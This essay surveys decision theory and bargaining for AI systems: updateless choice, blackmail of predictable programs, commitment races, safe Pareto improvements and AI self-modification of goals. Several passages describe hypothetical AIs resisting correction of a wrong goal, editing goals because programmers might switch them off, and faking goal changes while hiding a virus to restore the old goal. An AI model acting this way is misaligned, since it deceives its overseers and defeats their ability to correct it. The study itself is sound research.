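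Later critics have doubted that open-mindedness solves the basic problem. An agent gains by learning, but it sometimes also gains because others know that what it learns won't change its behaviour. It can't get both benefits from the same piece of information, so it still has to decide which discoveries should influence its behaviour, and a bad prior can mislead it about that too. Schmied remarks in passing, in a post on commitment theory, that the approach probably doesn't work. Macé and colleagues themselves list circumstances in which an open-minded agent might want to make itself closed-minded, for example if others would then treat it better. Such an agent would again have a reason to bind its later self, and updateless choice was supposed to make that unnecessary.

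An updateless agent can also disregard facts it knows. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging asks for another $10 every week because of the same coin toss, and would have paid $100 a week if the coin had landed the other way. By the agent's prior, a policy of paying gains an average of $45 a week, so the agent never stops paying. After two years it has handed over more than $1,000, even though it has always known how the coin landed. LessWrong's reference page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* acknowledges that UDT "in some senses, does not learn", and describes the open-minded approach as letting some probabilities change without fully updating on the evidence.

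In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai himself lists seven open problems and says he is "really not sure" that UDT is on the right track. One problem is what to do about selfish values, which the bomb case had already exposed. Another is that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code and reason about who else is running it, which humans can't do.

A third concerns a population of mostly UDT agents, with a few causal decision theorists whom nobody can identify. Random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If 90% of the population use UDT and cooperate, each of them averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The causal decision theorists defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The UDT agents are right to cooperate by their own standard,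 because they would get only 1 each if they all defected. But the causal decision theorists do better, so "our agents get more utility" is an awkward argument for UDT in this population. Dai thinks FDT's supporters might have interested more philosophers by presenting this work as a source of new puzzles rather than as a clear advance.

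## Blackmail of a predictable AI, and the race to commit first

Updateless choice looks absurd in the bomb problem, where the agent burns to death to save $100, but it looks more sensible when somebody is trying to extort money. Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts to extort money from a program that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher has the program's source code, so he can predict perfectly how the program would respond to a message. He also has a reputation for honesty, so the program believes what he tells it.

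### Counterfactual Blackmail

Counterfactual Blackmail simplifies Retro Blackmail by giving the program no chance to rewrite itself after the researcher gets its code. The virus would again cost each side at least $150 million unless the program paid $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if he is confident of getting the money. The virus lies dormant for a day after release, which gives the program time to pay.

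Once the virus is out, a program that uses CDT or EDT compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and pays. The researcher can work this out from the code, so he releases the virus and collects his money. He doesn't attack programs that would refuse to pay.

A CDT program that expected the blackmail would pay up to $100 million for a device that made it refuse, if it could install the device before the researcher got its code. A UDT program refuses without any device. By its prior, a policy of paying loses $100 million and one of refusing loses nothing, so it would refuse even if it saw a virus. Soares and Fallenstein compare this to the program acting as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's forecast.

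Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher is an imperfect predictor. Suppose he is right with probability p and releases the virus whenever he predicts payment. A payer then loses $100p million on average and a refuser loses $150(1 − p) million, so refusing is better if p is above 0.6. At 90% accuracy, a payer loses $90 million on average and a refuser $15 million. But a refuser who faces the virus because of a mistaken prediction will lose $150 million when it could have lost $100 million. Schwarz would presumably tell it to pay, as he would tell a person to pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin.

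### Evidential Blackmail

In the researcher's other scheme, the program has heard a rumour about the head of a company it has invested in, and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the program would pay him $100 million if it received a certain letter. He sends the letter if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program wouldn't pay. The letter explains all this, without revealing which of these two conditions was met, and asks for the money.

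| Program's policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay on receiving the letter | letter comes, program loses $100 million | no letter, program loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | no letter, program loses nothing | letter comes, program loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

An EDT program that receives the letter pays, because it loses $100 million given that it pays and $150 million, from a scandal, given that it refuses. Paying is evidence that there is no scandal, but it does nothing to prevent one. Before any letter arrives, the same program rates refusing as the better policy and would pay up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse.

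A CDT program refuses here without needing to be bound, because the scandal has either happened or not, and paying can't change that. FDT and UDT programs also refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with termites in place of the scandal and call it XOR Blackmail ("XOR" means "exactly one of these is true"). They point out that CDT and FDT refuse for different reasons. Suppose a program has refused and the scandal has broken. A CDT program concludes that if it had paid, it would have lost the $100 million as well, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. An FDT program concludes that if it had paid, the letter would never have come, but the scandal would have happened anyway.

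Defenders of EDT usually answer cases like the smoking lesion with the tickle defence. An agent that notices its own craving for a cigarette already has evidence that it may have the lesion, so smoking adds no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that this defence doesn't help with the letter. Even a program that knows its own motives perfectly, and knows that it is going to pay, still believes that refusing would mean a scandal.

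Casper cites the case in support of his Achilles Heel hypothesis, that even a superintelligent system could have a lasting weakness that rarely matters in ordinary use but that an adversary can exploit. He thinks people might deliberately build in some of these weaknesses to help contain a dangerous system. This weakness may not last, though, because an EDT program that evaluates the case before receiving a letter will choose to bind itself to refuse if it can, and a program that can edit its own code probably can.

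### When the blackmailer commits too

Refusing protects the program from the virus only because the researcher's decision depends on his forecast. Suppose he will release the virus with probability q whatever he predicts. A refuser then loses 150q on average, while a payer loses 100 regardless. Refusing is still the better policy if q is below two-thirds, but above that the program should pay. A blackmailer would therefore like to bind himself to release the virus, and to have the program know this before it settles on refusing, while the program would like to settle on refusing before he binds himself.

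Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining explains why each side wants to be the one that can't back down. In a simplified version of one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Any price in between is better for both than no sale, so it is unclear who should give way. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. If the seller knows about the bet, she has to sell for $16,000. The buyer gains power over her by giving up some of his freedom. But if she doesn't hear about the bet, or has made a similar bet herself, they may both lose the sale.

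The same thing can happen when two sides divide 100 units. Each makes a demand, and if the demands add up to no more than 100, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. A side that has visibly bound itself to demand 80 will get it, because the other side can do no better than ask for 20. If both have bound themselves to demand 80, both get nothing.

Suppose that two sides who stay flexible split the units equally, and let c be the chance that the other side binds itself to demand 80. The two options are then worth

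binding oneself: 80(1 − c)

staying flexible: 20c + 50(1 − c)

so binding is better if c is below 0.6. If each side binds itself exactly 60% of the time, neither can gain by changing its habits. They clash 36% of the time and average 32 units each, although they would each get 50 if nobody could bind themselves.

A delay in communication might put artificial agents in this position. In DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), two AI systems can each build a successor that will insist on 60% of some resource, but neither can immediately check what the other has built. By the time they find out, both may have locked in the demand.

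### Committing before thinking

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that advanced AI systems could end up racing to commit first. He is concerned with agents that choose acts purely for their expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. He calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they give in to credible threats unless doing so would damage their reputations too much. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

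Kokotajlo uses "committing first" to mean committing before learning what the others have committed to, which may not mean committing earlier in time. An agent might learn what they have committed to just by thinking hard about how they are likely to behave. If it finds that they won't back down, it will back down itself. So it has a reason to commit before thinking much, even though more thought would lead to better commitments. All the agents would be better off if everyone took longer, but each gains by committing sooner.

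Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why they might not be rare among AI systems. An AI system could make a lifelong commitment by altering its code, which humans can't do. Others could check the code, so the commitment would be more credible. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have already had language models read an opponent's code and write a program in response, in simple games. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about their reputations.

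As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Nothing terrible happened, because she couldn't bind herself to do it. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself either. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, but in 2020 he added a note calling them one of the most important things to think about.

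### Whether updateless agents escape the race

An updateless agent has less reason to rush to bind itself, because tomorrow it will still follow the policy that is best according to its prior. It can also learn as much as it likes about the other side without weakening its position, since it can ignore what it learns. So two updateless agents might seem able to take their time and avoid a clash.

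But Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a bundle of commitments at once, and DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, explains what can go wrong when two such agents meet. Each has decided not to let its demand depend on the other's, because that dependence would reduce its bargaining power. They are then like two drivers in a game of Chicken who must choose at the same time, and each will be as aggressive as its prior recommends.

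In the division of 100, suppose each agent's prior gives the other a 50% chance of insisting on 80. Insisting on 80 is then worth 40 on average and staying flexible is worth 35, so both insist and get nothing. Each has followed the policy that is best according to its own prior. Seeing the other's demand doesn't help, because each had already decided to ignore it. An ordinary causal decision theorist would have seen the demand and settled for 20. Open-mindedness wouldn't help either, since neither agent has overlooked a possibility.

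This outcome requires the agents to misjudge each other. Economists often assume that players' expectations are consistent with each other, as they are when both sides bind themselves 60% of the time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises a 2026 argument that this assumption hinders understanding of bargaining between AI systems, and that researchers should instead ask what the agents could reasonably believe. That seems right when the agents have never met and must commit before they can communicate.

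If the agents were exact copies and knew it, each would realise that the other would make the same demand, so both would ask for 50. DiGiovanni doubts that powerful AI systems will generally be so alike. Two systems could accept the same decision theory but describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts. Competition might not make them more alike, because the best way to bargain depends on the other agents a system meets. A system that mostly meets agents who give in easily does better by bargaining aggressively.

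Updateless choice therefore removes the need to commit quickly, but an aggressive prior can do the same damage as a hasty commitment. Being more intelligent may not help either, since the other side may be more intelligent too. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025 about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed that an agent could resist pressure by committing before it simulated the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

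### Telling a threat from a hard offer

An agent that refuses all threats must be able to recognise them. The virus is an easy case, because releasing it would cost the researcher $150 million and he would have no reason to do so if the program couldn't pay. It is much harder to classify the demand of a seller who refuses to take less than 80 for a painting that is worth 100 to the buyer. She may have another buyer who has offered 80, or she may have no other buyer and have bound herself to refuse less because she expects people to give in.

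One possible test is whether a seller would still walk away from a lower price if doing so couldn't influence anybody. She would if she had another buyer, which makes hers a hard offer rather than the near-threat of a seller who committed to her price just to influence the buyer. But the test requires knowing what she would have done in a situation that never arose. It also counts most strikes as threats, because striking workers give up their wages to influence their employer, yet many people think this is a fair way to bargain.

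Another test is whether refusing would leave the target worse off than if the other side had never appeared. By this test the virus is a threat, but neither seller is making one, because a buyer who refuses is no worse off than before. However, a seller who binds herself can still take an extra 30 units from a buyer who would otherwise have paid 50.

A buyer can lose money by rejecting a genuine claim or by giving in to a bluff. Suppose a fraction h of sellers really have another offer of 80, and the rest demand 80 only if they foresee that the buyer will accept, and otherwise settle for 50. A buyer who always accepts a demand for 80 gets 20 from every seller. One who always refuses gets nothing from the sellers with another offer and 50 from the rest, an average of 50(1 − h). Refusing is better only if h is below 0.6, so a buyer who can't tell the sellers apart needs to know how common each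 kind is.

Two agents may also disagree about what counts as bullying. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

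Suppose systems A and B have to divide 100 units of computing power. A can use all of it, while B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, it will ask for 67, and if B follows Nash, it will ask for 50. Each believes that its own demand is fair and that the other is a bully. If both have bound themselves to punish bullies, they will fight over the 17 units by which their demands exceed the total.

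### Fair demands and gradual concessions

A common suggestion is to make fair demands and to reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. A buyer who thinks 50 is fair might accept a demand for 80 with probability 0.6. The seller then expects only 0.6 × 80 = 48, so she would do better to ask for 50. The buyer doesn't have to decide whether the demand is a threat, and a seller who really has another offer will still make a sale 60% of the time.

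DiGiovanni points out that this works only if the other side adopts the same policy or adjusts its demand to the buyer's policy. The buyer has no guarantee of either, because the seller may also have deliberately chosen a policy that doesn't give in to the other side's demands. If she has already bound herself to ask for 80, the buyer's policy leaves the painting unsold 40% of the time.

Yudkowsky has proposed a procedure for sides that disagree about what is fair. Each side first offers the outcome it considers fair. After each rejection, it offers an outcome that is worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. For example, it might move from 100 each to 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then to 96 and 98. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the two series of offers should meet. The result is wasteful but much better than a war, and neither side gains by starting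 from a more selfish idea of fairness.

The difficulty is getting both sides to take part. DiGiovanni imagines an AI system called Clippy that is confident its opponent, Friendly, will back down if there is a real danger of war. Clippy reasons that if it agrees to the procedure, Friendly will have less to fear and will demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part. But to trust this promise, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had opted out.

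### Making failed bargaining less costly

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies catastrophic conflict between AI systems, are working on a remedy called a safe Pareto improvement, which doesn't require agreement about fairness. It is a change to how the sides bargain that makes them all better off, or at least no worse off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, they could make the same demands as before but agree that if talks fail, they will simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting. Another approach is to give an AI system a surrogate goal, so that anyone making threats targets something the system's owner doesn't mind losing.

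In the division of 100, the two sides could agree that if both insist on 80, each will get 20, the same as it would get by giving in. If each still binds itself 60% of the time, this raises the average payoff from 32 to 39.2. But the agreement makes binding oneself less risky. If the other side binds itself with probability c, binding is now worth 80(1 − c) + 20c, which is more than staying flexible is worth unless the other side is certain to bind itself. If both sides respond to this incentive, they will always insist on 80 and get 20 each, less than the 32 they averaged without the agreement.

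DiGiovanni's agenda discusses two conditions that might prevent this. Under "participation independence", a side makes the same demand whether or not the other accepts the fallback, so the other side knows that accepting won't count against it. But both sides could still raise their demands in advance because they expect the fallback to be in place. The stricter condition, "foreknowledge independence", rules this out by requiring a side to demand only what it would have demanded if it had known that the other would refuse the fallback. In the division of 100, this condition keeps the sides from always insisting on 80. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether the stricter condition is necessary.

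Even when a good fallback is available, a side may opt out of it to look tougher. The sides may also disagree about which fallback to use. When both insist on 80 and each receives 20, 60 units are left over, and each side would prefer an agreement that gave it some of them, so they face a new form of the original bargaining problem. In 2024, DiGiovanni and two colleagues published conditions under which agents would choose to use the same fallback, but their result assumes that the agents commit independently and can verify what each would have done in other circumstances.

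Other work assumes less about what agents can check in advance. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify only after the event. For some settings, they give efficient methods for finding out whether a safe improvement exists, and they prove that the problem is computationally hard in others.

DiGiovanni expects that AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe will probably use safe improvements without being told to, but an early system, or the people supervising it, might rule them out by accident, for instance through a crude commitment with no exceptions. The agenda, published in April 2026, therefore includes tests of whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, outside experts at a February workshop had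 urged the center to look for unmistakably bad behaviour of this kind and to clear up more of the conceptual confusion. The timing matters because two systems that have irrevocably bound themselves to demand 80, with no exceptions, can't agree on a fallback afterwards.

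## An AI that rewrites its own goal to be trusted or feared

An AI system that could edit its own utility function could also bind itself before it bargains by making itself want to do whatever it would be useful for others to expect, like Donald with his pride. Omohundro's argument, however, implies that it would usually leave its goal alone. A paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist, would reject a change that made it care about thumbtacks instead, because it would judge the change only by the number of paperclips.

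In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this motive "goal-content integrity". He thinks it is in a sense more fundamental than the motive to survive, because software can copy itself or move to another machine. Losing one body would matter little to a paperclip maximiser if its copies went on making paperclips.

### A theorem about leaving the goal alone

Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At each step in their model, the agent chooses both an action and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the AI type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives everything the maximum score. Suppose the AI expects to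 win 60 of its next 100 games if it keeps trying, and 5 if it stops caring about winning.

Whether it types the command depends on how its designers had it evaluate the future. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future game with the utility function it will have by then. It expects a score of 100 with the edit and 60 without, so it makes the edit. An "ignorant" agent scores the games with its present utility function but assumes it will keep playing as it does now. It expects 60 wins either way, so it is indifferent and might make the edit. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts how the edit will change its play. It expects only 5 wins after the edit, so it leaves its goal alone.

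The realistic agent values an act a, combined with a switch to the policy π′, at

Q(a, π′) = E[u + γV(π′)]

Here u is the utility of the next step, V(π′) is what the new policy will achieve after that, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent measures both u and V by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best policy, it will keep choosing acts that are just as good by its original utility function, even after it switches policies. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster. The earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* covered an agent that edits itself only when it strictly gains, while this one also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

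The theorem is reassuring only if the original goal was good. If the designers specified that goal wrongly, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what people value, the agent will prefer to modify itself to stop learning.

The theorem also assumes that the agent never makes even a slightly bad choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent whose plan may fall short of the best one by up to ε, as judged at the start. By step t, self-modification may have cost it as much as

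min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

of the value it could still have achieved. The second term is the most it could ever achieve if each step is worth at most 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, so that the most it can achieve is 10. The loss can grow to about 1 after 44 steps and to the full 10 after 66. This happens because the agent discounts the future. An edit that will ruin it 66 steps from now costs less than 0.01 by today's reckoning, so even a nearly perfect agent may make it.

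Errors in an agent's knowledge don't compound in this way. An agent that chooses perfectly according to a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step loses at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. It has no reason to make itself worse by its own slightly wrong standard. Tětek and colleagues describe worst cases, and the growing loss matters only to people who care more about the distant future than the agent does. They think such people are likely to exist, since designers may add discounting just to make the agent's calculations manageable.

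Both papers assume that self-modification has no direct effect on the agent's surroundings. The agent's next observation can depend on its actions, but not on changes it has made to its own goal. Everitt and colleagues call this a mainly technical assumption. But it leaves out anyone who can see the agent's goal and responds to it, and those are the people who might give the agent a reason to change that goal.

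### Gaining by the old goal

In 2008, Omohundro described an exception to goal preservation in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off. An opponent who sees this desire may decide not to attack. Bostrom adds that an agent may miss good deals if nobody trusts it to do its part, so it might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify this. He also lists less strategic reasons for an agent to change its goals. It may want to become a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one, or part of its utility function may take up more storage than it is worth.

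*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions that should account for most of the strategic cases. The agent must expect the change to leave it better off by its old utility function, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function, at least in part. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in the universe would fail the second condition and would probably keep its goal.

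An agent that keeps its old goal and merely acts as the new one would require won't always get the same benefit, because others may be responding to the goal itself, as the billionaire's scanner responds to an intention to drink the toxin.

Suppose Alice can help the paperclip maximiser make 10 tonnes of paperclips, and it promises her a reward that will reduce its total by 3 tonnes. Once she has helped, the AI will have 7 tonnes if it keeps the promise and 10 if it doesn't, so it will break the promise. Alice foresees this and doesn't help, and the AI gets nothing. Now suppose the AI edits its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 5 tonnes. Breaking the promise is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 and keeping it is worth 7, so the AI will keep it. If Alice can see the edit, she helps, and the AI ends up with 7 tonnes. The bargain is the same as the hitchhiker's, except that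 the AI binds itself by changing its preferences instead of by contract.

A good reputation might also persuade Alice, but Miller and colleagues point out that the ability to edit goals makes reputations less valuable. An AI that has cheated someone can win back trust by editing itself, so it has less to lose by cheating. The ability also makes it harder for an AI to leave its goals unedited. Miller and colleagues compare this to having a well-known spell that would force you to tell the truth on a first date or at a criminal trial. If you could cast it and didn't, people would trust you less than if the spell had never existed.

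In their main story, a paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers are likely to switch it off. Promising to respect their welfare would be worthless, because the AI would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it gives a third of the weight to the rest of humanity, and rewrites its code so that people can check the change more easily. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

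The AI also edits itself to hate giving in to blackmail, and makes sure that potential blackmailers know this. A similar edit could protect it from Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger claims to control the whole universe and threatens to destroy 10^20 paperclips unless the AI hands over a million. If the AI gives this story a probability of 10^−12, its expected loss from refusing is 100 million paperclips, so it gives in. It could avoid this by editing itself to stop caring about such improbable threats, or to want revenge on people who make them. Editing itself to hate accepting a small share would also help it in bargaining, unless the other side had done the same.

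### The castle and the green paperclips

Miller and colleagues describe a case in which an AI would do worse if it made itself incapable of lying. The AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and it will soon find out which. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, and one who knows it is weak will destroy it. An attacker who can't tell will only raid the surrounding fields. Say that the AI loses 100 units of utility if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided.

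If everyone knows that the AI can lie, nothing it says about the castle has any effect, and it always loses 20. If everyone knows that it can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true. Its silence then reveals that the castle is weak, so it loses 100 half the time, for an average loss of 50.

The honest AI does worse because it can't resist announcing good news. Before inspecting the castle, it would pay up to 30 for a device that kept it silent whatever it found, because the attacker would then learn nothing from its silence and would raid only the fields. An updateless agent that couldn't lie would keep quiet about a strong castle without the device, as long as the attacker could predict its silence.

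An AI could also edit its goal so that its enemies' attacks serve the original one. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents could visibly give itself an intense hatred of green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and each one would count as a success under its original goal. But its later self really would hate green paperclips, and might give up many ordinary ones to stop anyone making them. The edit is worthwhile only if the enemies make more paperclips than the later self gives up.

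### How a goal can end up reversed

An agent that judges each change to its goal by its current goal may approve a series of changes that is disastrous by its original goal. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each makes it binding by rewriting its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

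To see how this goes wrong, suppose there would be 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks without the alliance, and 60 of each with it. The paperclip maximiser's first utility function, U1, counts only paperclips, so the maximiser agrees to replace it with U2, which averages the numbers of paperclips and thumbtacks. A war with the third AI would leave 30 of each, while giving in would leave no paperclips and 100 thumbtacks.

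| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by U1 | Value by U2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No alliance | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Alliance | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| War with the third AI | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Giving in to the third AI | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Under U2, giving in is better than war, so the AI adopts U3, which assigns negative value to paperclips. It agreed to both changes and calculated correctly each time, but it now works against the only thing it originally wanted.

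As a safeguard, Miller and colleagues suggest that when the AI adopts U2, it should also give itself an enormous dislike of any further change that would leave it worse off by U1. It would then refuse the third AI's demand, because 0 is less than 30. If it added a similar dislike each time it changed its goal, it would make only changes that were improvements by every utility function it had ever had.

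But the safeguard makes the AI a less trustworthy ally. Suppose the third AI had favoured paperclips and opposed thumbtacks, and its terms would have produced 100 paperclips and no thumbtacks. Accepting them would be worth 50 by U2 and 100 by U1, so the safeguard would let the former paperclip maximiser abandon thumbtacks. The safeguard protects paperclips from thumbtacks but not the other way round. An ally can foresee this and might reasonably demand that it protect both.

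Allies also have to worry that the change isn't permanent. The AI would best serve its old goal by making others believe it had changed when it hadn't. It could also make a real change but hide a virus near its code that would later restore the old goal. The edited AI wouldn't want the old goal back, so it would have to spend resources searching for viruses that its earlier self might have planted. It couldn't rely on its memories for this, because its earlier self might have tampered with them.

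Miller and colleagues argue that if competition is fierce enough, very little of an AI's original goal will survive. They imagine many AIs with the same technology competing for the resources they need to survive. An AI that puts 51% of its weight on not betraying its friends makes a better ally than one that puts 50% on it, so each gains by sacrificing slightly more of its own goal than its neighbours do. In the end, nearly all the weight goes on influencing others, and the survivors may have almost identical utility functions. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing on a limit, but each would be tempted to cheat by making a further edit that only one neighbour could see. The AIs might also keep different goals. If aggressive AIs do well against passive ones but badly against each other, some of each kind will survive.

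### Delegates and evolved preferences

Economists have studied the same advantage in people who act through delegates. In their survey *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) credit Schelling with the insight that sending a delegate whose incentives differ from one's own can help in bargaining. The best delegate is often less desperate to reach agreement.

The same trick works between competing firms. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 120 minus their total output, and production is free. If both maximise profit, each makes 40 units and earns 1,600. Now suppose one owner hands control to an AI manager that values each unit sold at 30 on top of its profit, and lets the rival see this. The AI makes 60 units, the rival cuts back to 30, and the owner's profit rises to 1,800. But if both owners do this, each choosing the extra value per sale that maximises their own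 profit given the other's choice, both AIs value a sale at an extra 24, each makes 48 units, and each firm earns only 1,152.

In this example, customers at least get a lower price. Hadfield and Koh worry about bargaining, where a "race to the bottom" could destroy what the parties are bargaining over. An owner can change a human manager's preferences only so much, but could in principle give an AI almost any preferences. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility that an AI might choose its own next preferences for strategic reasons, as the paperclip maximiser does.

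Useful preferences can also spread without anyone choosing them. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach to studying this in 1992. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) explains that preferences shape behaviour, behaviour determines fitness, and fitness determines which preferences become more common. A preference for something other than one's own material payoff can raise that payoff if other people see the preference and respond to it.

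*Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) proves a precise result about this. Let p be the probability that players observe their opponents' preferences, and let a* be an outcome in which each player takes one definite act. The outcome is stable, roughly, if newcomers with other preferences can't displace the population that produces it. Then:

if for every p̄ in (0, 1) there is some p in (p̄, 1) for which a* is stable, a* is weakly Pareto efficient

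which means that no other outcome would give every player a higher material payoff.

The theorem rules out mutual defection as a stable outcome in a prisoner's dilemma when preferences are almost always visible. Suppose everyone defects, and a few newcomers arrive who want to cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. They do as well as the rest against defectors and better among themselves, so they spread. But the theorem gives only a necessary condition for stability, so it doesn't imply that cooperation will last. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* finds that when agents can also choose their partners, selfish preferences and preferences for efficient outcomes can each fail to prevail.

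### A commitment that undermines itself

People mostly can't see each other's preferences, but they may soon act through AI agents whose rules others can check. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 20 November 2026) models what happens when people can choose a "moral AI" that can only cooperate. Choosing one restricts what a person's agent can do but leaves her preferences unchanged, so it is closer to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast than to the paperclip maximiser rewriting its own goal.

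In the model, random pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma. In Ao and Wu's example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A fraction x of people are conditional cooperators, who get an extra 3 units of satisfaction, but no extra money, from mutual cooperation. The rest are selfish. Nobody can see anyone else's type. Without AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half the population.

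Moral AI lowers this threshold to one-sixth, because a conditional cooperator who sees that an opponent's AI must cooperate is willing to cooperate too. If x is 0.4, 70% of the conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI, which leads to some cooperation where there would have been none. Selfish people never adopt it, since they do better by exploiting those who have. Selfish people earn 2.12 on average and conditional cooperators earn 1.31, while everyone would have earned 1 without the AI.

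If higher earners become more common over time, conditional cooperators become scarcer. Once their share has fallen to one-sixth, nobody wants the moral AI any more, and the population is more selfish than it would have been if the AI had never existed. Making the AI harder to recognise reduces this decline. If people can identify an opponent's AI only 80% of the time, adoption ends while the share is still about 0.21. An AI that occasionally lets its user defect worsens the decline, because people want it for longer.

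The users may be making a mistake by committing to cooperate with everybody. The paperclip maximiser, by contrast, promised to reward Alice only if she helped. Ao and Wu find that if people can look at an opponent's AI and refuse to play, there is an equilibrium in which everyone adopts the moral AI, avoids anyone who doesn't, and earns 3. Selfish people have no advantage in that equilibrium, though they do in others.

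*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioural experiments in which handing a decision to an autonomous agent seems to work as a commitment. Delegating stops people from changing course mid-game, perhaps in anger at what others have done.

### How much behaviour reveals

The paperclip maximiser gains from editing its goal only if Alice can tell that it has done so. Suppose she helps an edited AI with probability p and an unedited one with probability q. Editing then yields an expected 7p tonnes of paperclips and not editing yields 10q, so the AI gains by editing only if p is more than 10/7 of q. The ratio must be much higher if the edited AI has to give up a larger share of its paperclips. If sparing humanity would leave it with a hundredth of the paperclips it could otherwise make, it gains by really changing its goal only if people are more than 100 times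 as likely to let a changed AI run as an unchanged one.

Miller and colleagues expect an AI's actions to reveal its goals. The AI could mislead people by acting against its interests, but it would have to give something up to do so. They also suggest that an AI might treat life on Earth well as a signal to powerful agents it expects to meet elsewhere in the universe.

There are limits to what anyone could learn this way. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer who has watched an AI in one environment can infer about its choices in a new one. Their assumptions strongly favour the observer: the AI always chooses what it thinks best, the observer knows the AI's utility function, and the AI has accurate beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it.

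In the paper's example, an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The first treatment works for 40% of ordinary patients and the second for 60%. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit all the existing data. Under one, the first treatment would work for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. Nobody can tell from the AI's record which model it has learned, so nobody can predict which treatment it will choose for these patients.

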